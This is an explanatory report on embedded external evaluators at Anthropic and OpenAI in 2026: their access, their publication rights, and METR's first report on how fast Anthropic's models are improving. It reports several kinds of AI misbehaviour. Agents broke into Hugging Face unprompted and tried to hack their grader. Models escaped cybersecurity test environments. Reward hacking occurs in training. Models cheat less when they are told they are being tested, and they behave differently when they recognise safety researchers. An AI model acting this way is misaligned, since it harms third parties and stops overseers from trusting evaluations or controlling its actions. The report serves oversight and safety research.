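# Standing external auditors of frontier AI labs and the limits of continuing oversight

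## What a standing external auditor is and how AI labs came to have them

A standing external auditor is an outside body that checks a company continuously or repeatedly, rather than once before it releases a product. Banks and nuclear plants have had such overseers for decades. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to admit them only in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened its internal systems in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Both companies acted voluntarily, and the auditors can investigate and report but cannot order either company to change anything.

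### Evaluation, audit, supervision and monitoring

Several different activities go by similar names. In an evaluation, the evaluator gives a model tasks and records what it can do, or what it tends to do when nobody stops it. An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a lab's monitoring software covers every AI agent working inside the company and how staff responded to its last alarm, which testing the model alone would not show.

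Supervision is continuing review of a firm by a public authority that can also order changes, as bank examiners can. A corporate monitor has a narrower purpose. It is an outside person or firm placed inside a company under a court judgment or settlement, usually after wrongdoing, to report on whether the company is keeping to the terms. If the company is not, a court or prosecutor can act on the report.

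The outsiders now working in AI labs are usually called embedded evaluators, meaning evaluators whose staff work inside the company and use its equipment and systems. Their job is partly auditing, which includes checking a company's commitments, though assessing alignment is mostly evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wanted them to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of its models and training processes, meaning whether these produce systems that reliably do what their developers intend. An audit also needs a standard, and Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that none exists for a rigorous audit of an AI lab. For now, an auditor has little to hold a lab to except the lab's own commitments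 and the auditor's own judgement of the risk.

How much any such overseer can achieve depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What does the overseer see? Access can range from a remote connection to a finished model up to employee-like access, which is close to what the company's own risk staff have and includes internal tools, documents and people.
2. What may it publish? A company may keep a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the report before publication. It may also offer an attestation, a formal statement that a fact is true, which the auditor can then publish.
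3. Who appoints and pays it? Overseers sometimes drift toward the interests or outlook of those they oversee, a process that students of regulation call capture.
4. What law backs it? A legal mandate is a law, court order or contract that gives the overseer its task and its right to information.
5. What follows from a finding? Enforcement power is the power to impose a consequence, such as a fine, an order or a halt, on a company that does not comply.

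### Outside testing before the autumn of 2026

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often tested a model's final checkpoint, the version to be released, shortly before the release. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues noted that external evaluators often had little time and limited access to the model and to information, which can make their results less rigorous and less trustworthy. They added that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

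One exercise from early 2026 looked more like standing oversight. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies rather than single models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of any release date. Each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while it works toward an answer. The companies also gave METR non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

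In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system grading them.

Apollo Research concluded from the incident that, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development, a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo also pointed to more general weaknesses of late testing. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

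Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it has a stake in it. Its point about timing still holds, because nobody can learn from a finished model alone what happened during its training or internal use. Embedding an evaluator in the company does not obviously solve the separate problem of models recognising tests. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, had found in August that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised someone. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not really know how to solve this.

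By then some of the pressure for a slowdown was coming from inside the industry. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other AI leaders supported "pacing" the advance of AI's capabilities. Anthropic had also had incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently. The agreement ran for eight weeks, could be extended if both parties agreed, and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

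### Amodei's proposal of 12 September 2026

Amodei published his essay on the Saturday after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, described the essay as a response to the alarm that followed and to the loudest calls yet for the US government to step in.

Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He wrote that, left unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It had caused little damage, but he worried that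 within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain in the essay's opening argument how he arrived at that timeframe. Amodei refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

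By pacing he meant that companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and that third-party evaluators would confirm they had. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, which left researchers with little to study. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

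The plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require the same of other labs.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors.
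- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each lab has reason to hold back only if it is confident that the others are doing the same, and it cannot see their training runs. Published reports don't fully solve this problem. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled out. An outsider with ongoing access can look for what the company left out.

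Anthropic later gave a further reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information in the public's place and report their reasoned conclusions, so the public's trust depends on the evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei promised them the right to publish key findings without editorial control, although Anthropic kept a right to redact certain kinds of information.

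### From the pledges to the first teams

Altman answered the same day, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and saying that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. On 15 September Altman went further and wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026).

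The White House took up the idea of outside checks within weeks. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include using outside evaluators. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here refers to AI in general. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding".

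Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, the target of the July break-in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first public report from inside the company, followed on 5 November. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development.

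OpenAI presented its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed and noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise of 12 September.

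It is debatable whether engagements this short make anyone a standing auditor. OpenAI's six-week pilot is closer to a single long audit unless the company renews it, though the words "first phase" suggest that it means to continue. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), by contrast, reported an offer with no end date when Amodei's essay came out.

### A first workable check, or a substitute for regulation

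Supporters see these arrangements as the first outside check on frontier labs that could work. Apollo Research considers external testing meaningful only if evaluators have the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI has fallen short of its promise, but he welcomed the pilot as valuable work by credible partners that nobody had forced on the company. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security firm XBOW, has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In comments to CNBC, relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), he said that evaluators have no veto but can find and record risks that the developer missed, which ensures that the company knows about them when it decides about a release.

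Critics argue that an auditor without a veto provides little oversight. In the same report, Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, argued that if the company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without anyone's help. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, went further, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that presenting METR as a meaningful check is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's claim that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that the proposal came from the head of the company that is currently winning the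 race and preparing to sell shares to the public. For Karpf, the main question is whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

Nobody in this dispute thinks the evaluators can stop a lab. The two main disagreements are whether a published finding changes what a company does when there is no penalty behind it, and whether voluntary oversight helps bring about a law or takes its place. Ough suggested that Amodei's plan might last because it could keep legislators from regulating the labs.

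Amodei's record doesn't fit that suspicion well. His September essay asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other labs, and he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation whose five principles included audits and embedded evaluators. Gyges and Karpf wrote after the September essay but before the rest of this. But a voluntary scheme can displace regulation even if its author didn't intend it to, and the critics have better evidence for that concern. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, judged that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the summer's safety failures, with only a vague reference to future laws. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility"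 for safety and treated the matter as settled.

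## What the auditors may see inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic lets six METR staff use almost the same internal tools as its own risk team. OpenAI assigns each of its four evaluators a defined subject and provides selected materials for studying it. How much this difference matters depends on where the risks arise and whether an evaluator could find them from outside.

### What a test of the finished model misses

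A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and its staff often use the model inside the company long before customers can. An outside evaluator who receives only the last version sees only the end of this process. This was Apollo Research's main argument against late testing.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. A model can learn to get high scores without doing the task as intended. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions during this training. A test of the final version might reveal this tendency, but not when it began or what caused it.

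Some training errors are even harder to see afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed. Because of a configuration mistake, the company had rewarded a model in 8% of training episodes partly for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such rewards could teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. Someone who read that reasoning later without the training records would have no particular reason to distrust it.

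Inside the company, AI agents write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with a lot of autonomy and access to sensitive systems. These agents can do harm before any pre-release test, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has also disclosed three incidents in which models in cybersecurity tests reached the internet and got into other organisations' production systems.

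Whether such an agent succeeds also depends on the company's safeguards, which cannot be assessed by testing the model. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

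Outsiders therefore need more than the finished model, but a company could send them logs and copies of its systems instead of having them work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues object that evaluators would struggle to verify that a copy matches the real system, which changes constantly, and that remote access exposes login credentials that an attacker could steal. Evaluators on site can use the company's own devices in secure rooms, ask follow-up questions, and compare what the company gave them with what they observe. They accept that remote evaluators could in theory have the same access as remote employees, so where evaluators work matters less than what they can access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's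 decisions.

### METR's pilots

METR gained its current access in stages. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence it received consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

The pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed them between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the report in May. The companies gave METR access to their models, details of their internal AI use, and information about what the models could do and how the pace of progress was changing.

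The companies controlled the release of their own information, but none had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small edits in response to their comments. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot silently, for any reason. The report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR acknowledged that it offered this exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

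The report also drew on an experiment that an Anthropic employee had started separately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent three weeks in March working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer. The researcher found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, including one that METR considered "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the most direct evidence so far that an outsider working inside a lab can find things that remote testing would probably miss.

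A second visit showed that working on site does not guarantee access. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had planned to spend two days but stayed for six. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The material, about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, was too much for people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

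### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

The arrangement that Anthropic announced in October removes some of these obstacles. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six METR staff can use the company's tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. The company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

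This comes close to the standard that Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is parity with employees who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers. They would also give evaluators a right to any further information they request, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. Under parity, though, evaluators will also miss whatever the company keeps from its own risk team.

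The public sees less than the evaluators do. Before METR's first report from inside Anthropic appeared, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators, Accenture and SecureBio, less access than it gives METR. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. These are mostly tests of models, although Anthropic presented the partnership in September as a step toward its promise to embed evaluators. SecureBio has previously tested AI models through external interfaces.

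### OpenAI's four agreements

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under the November agreements, access depends on what each assessment needs, rather than starting from the access that any group of employees has. It can include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers. OpenAI describes these as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

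Apollo Research's six-person team is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
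4. Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo also gets computing power for its own tests and access to researchers who can explain the context. Together the claims cover most of the stages that a final test leaves out. Each is also specific enough for Apollo to confirm or refute, which partly makes up for the lack of a general auditing standard.

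In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did in training and testing, and examine the monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz quotes these terms.

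Transluce has a narrower task. From early December, its staff are reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

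Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz wrote that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well improve safety, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing because the findings go mainly to the company.

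| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Near parity with the company's risk team (METR) | What each agreed assessment needs |
| Subject | Risk assessments by METR; model and safeguard testing by Accenture | Subversion (Apollo Research); one large training run and monitoring (METR); alignment tests (Transluce); model internals (Goodfire) |
| Team | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo Research; staff whom OpenAI approves from Transluce |
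| Duration | No end date for METR | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Narrower or supporting roles | Accenture and SecureBio, with less access than METR | Goodfire, working mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### OpenAI's terms against Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the employee-like access that Altman promised, and it has no obvious reason to play down its own project.

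Other researchers have made the same criticism of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

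That last condition could weaken one of the main advantages of having evaluators on site. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may tell these evaluators about concerns they have never raised with management, but an employee who knows that OpenAI will learn of the conversation is less likely to start it.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the company's approach, writing that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

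There is a reasonable case for limiting access, because an evaluator who moves freely around a lab will overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting evaluators to what relevant internal staff can see. A fixed scope also works well for testing a particular claim, but badly for finding problems that nobody thought to include, and the July break-in was partly such a problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls that limit what those agents can reach. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and none centres on containment, even though the break-in began when agents escaped from their isolated test environment.

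The pilot falls short of what Altman described, but it is substantial as a set of separate audits. METR can follow its own leads within a very large training run, and Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders can see where the limits mattered. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details. That follow-up will be a better test of whether OpenAI is working toward employee-like access or has replaced it with something smaller.

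### Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

The other four companies in the White House accord do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December 2026. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has tried a different form of outside testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a pilot that runs evaluations in cryptographically secure environments, so that two parties can test a model together without trusting each other with their secrets. The evaluator's questions stay confidential, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay confidential too. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google used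 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025.

This method could make test scores more trustworthy, and it avoids the risk of leaks from having outsiders in the office. But it still tests a model from outside, so an evaluator would not learn how Google trained the model, what Google's internal agents do, or whether its monitors were running.

### What access cannot solve

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks Amodei's plan underestimates the work. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Someone who built a system can tell an auditor which of a thousand files matters and which safeguard staff routinely switch off. On this view, the limits on talking to employees are a more serious weakness in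 OpenAI's pilot than any missing dataset. However, auditors who befriend the staff may find it harder to criticise them.

Auditors also need to understand what people tell them. Chiodo argues that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. A team of six cannot meet that standard at a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

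Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting a model that schemes against its developers takes skills that building models does not, and that an outside organisation can develop those skills and use them at several companies. This is a good reason to have specialists, though it covers only one kind of risk. Apollo adds that the arrangement works only if such assessments become normal across the industry, since one cooperative company would not be enough to sustain the expertise.

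Few organisations are ready to do this work. METR carried out both early embedded assessments, one of them with Redwood Research, and now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues expect the work to strain evaluators more than developers, because evaluators may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing. Growing demand should eventually bring more people into the field. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity, but money alone won't produce experienced auditors quickly. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

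The models create another difficulty. In Transluce's August study of how models respond to who is asking, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter of these were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude was given tasks that had nothing to do with the user, such as predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, grading an answer, or responding to a borderline harmful request.

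When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it reasoned more often before answering. A few names had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Eight of the ten names with the largest effects belonged to safety researchers. The team then tested 24 models from six families, and 22 of them reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users.

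Zhong and colleagues did not find these shifts obviously harmful. They matter for embedded evaluation because evaluators are often people whom models recognise, and some coding tools show the model the user's email address. A known safety researcher may therefore be studying a slightly different model from the one other staff use. Invented names don't fully solve this, since tests that use them could miss behaviour that appears only with real and important people. Recognition has also become less visible in models' reasoning. In the Askell comparison, an older Claude model mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%.

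Models can also behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

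Deeper access helps somewhat here. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it has recognised a test, which nobody can do through an ordinary chat interface. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. An embedded evaluator with access to the model's internals could investigate that.

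Evaluators inside a company can also study records of a model's ordinary work outside tests. Apollo will need such records to support its claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Chiodo favours this approach and told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model when it does not think they are looking. Steinhardt was less convinced by human review of random samples, because it finds problems only after they have happened.

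## What the auditors may publish, and what the first embedded report showed

METR may publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's consent, but Anthropic may remove the evidence behind them. Anthropic removed a lot of evidence from METR's first embedded report, published on 5 November 2026. OpenAI has similar terms with its assessors and also limits what they may report from conversations with employees or about models that only its staff use.

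### From a draft to a published report

The auditor sends the company a draft. The company checks it for confidential information and names the passages it wants removed. The auditor removes them, notes where the removal affects a conclusion, and publishes. OpenAI's terms also include a disclosure period, so the company can ask an assessor to delay a report. This can be sensible, for example when a report describes a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed yet.

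Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic described its right to redact commercially sensitive information as narrow, and gave information about computing power and training as examples. Even if those categories are narrow, a study of how fast a lab is improving its models depends on that information. The right that applied to METR's November reports was also broader on paper, covering any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording leaves it to Anthropic to keep the redactions narrow.

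In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depends significantly on what was removed. This stops readers from mistaking an incomplete public argument for the whole argument. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

### What OpenAI's assessors may report

Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI. One will cover whether training gave the models an incentive for subversion, and the other will cover tests, internal use, and whether monitors could detect subversive reasoning. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability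 to assess them.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI follows this rule. Embarrassing evidence from inside a lab is usually also confidential, so the company will nearly always have a legitimate reason to remove it. Apollo will know what a removed passage contained, but can only describe the effect of removing it.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the monitoring records or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, and makes OpenAI answerable for whatever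 it attests. It works worst when nobody has written a fact down, which is when an auditor most needs to rely on employees.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI has the right to see it early and request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because much of the case for embedded evaluation depends on what happens before release. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members oversee OpenAI's management but are still part of OpenAI's own governance.

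Both organisations can at least describe the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Neither has published results from its pilot yet, so METR's work at Anthropic is the only completed example of such rules in practice.

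### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

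The work therefore began a month before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. At the start of the assessment, METR negotiated for information, and Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It also could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and the company turned down some of its requests for data, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

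The employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October overlapped with only the last two weeks of this work, and METR still reported that it could not search the systems freely. The assessment therefore mostly reflects the older, narrower arrangement. It gives little indication of what six people with nearly the same tools as the company's risk team could find.

Even so, METR learned things that no outsider could have worked out from product launches. Anthropic told it when each model became available to most employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When the internal models are included, a lasting acceleration becomes the more plausible reading.

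Anthropic also influenced the scope of the work. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, which matters a great deal for a company promising to give safety more time. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so it could report that the check was dropped but had no finding to publish.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

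Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team gave a wide range around the estimate.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score developed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

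| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast as before. The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or what to assume about the spread of difficulty among the tasks. Varying those choices produces the wider range, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At the lower end of that range, progress hardly accelerated.

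METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it is. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with its models scoring so near the maximum that further progress is hard to measure.

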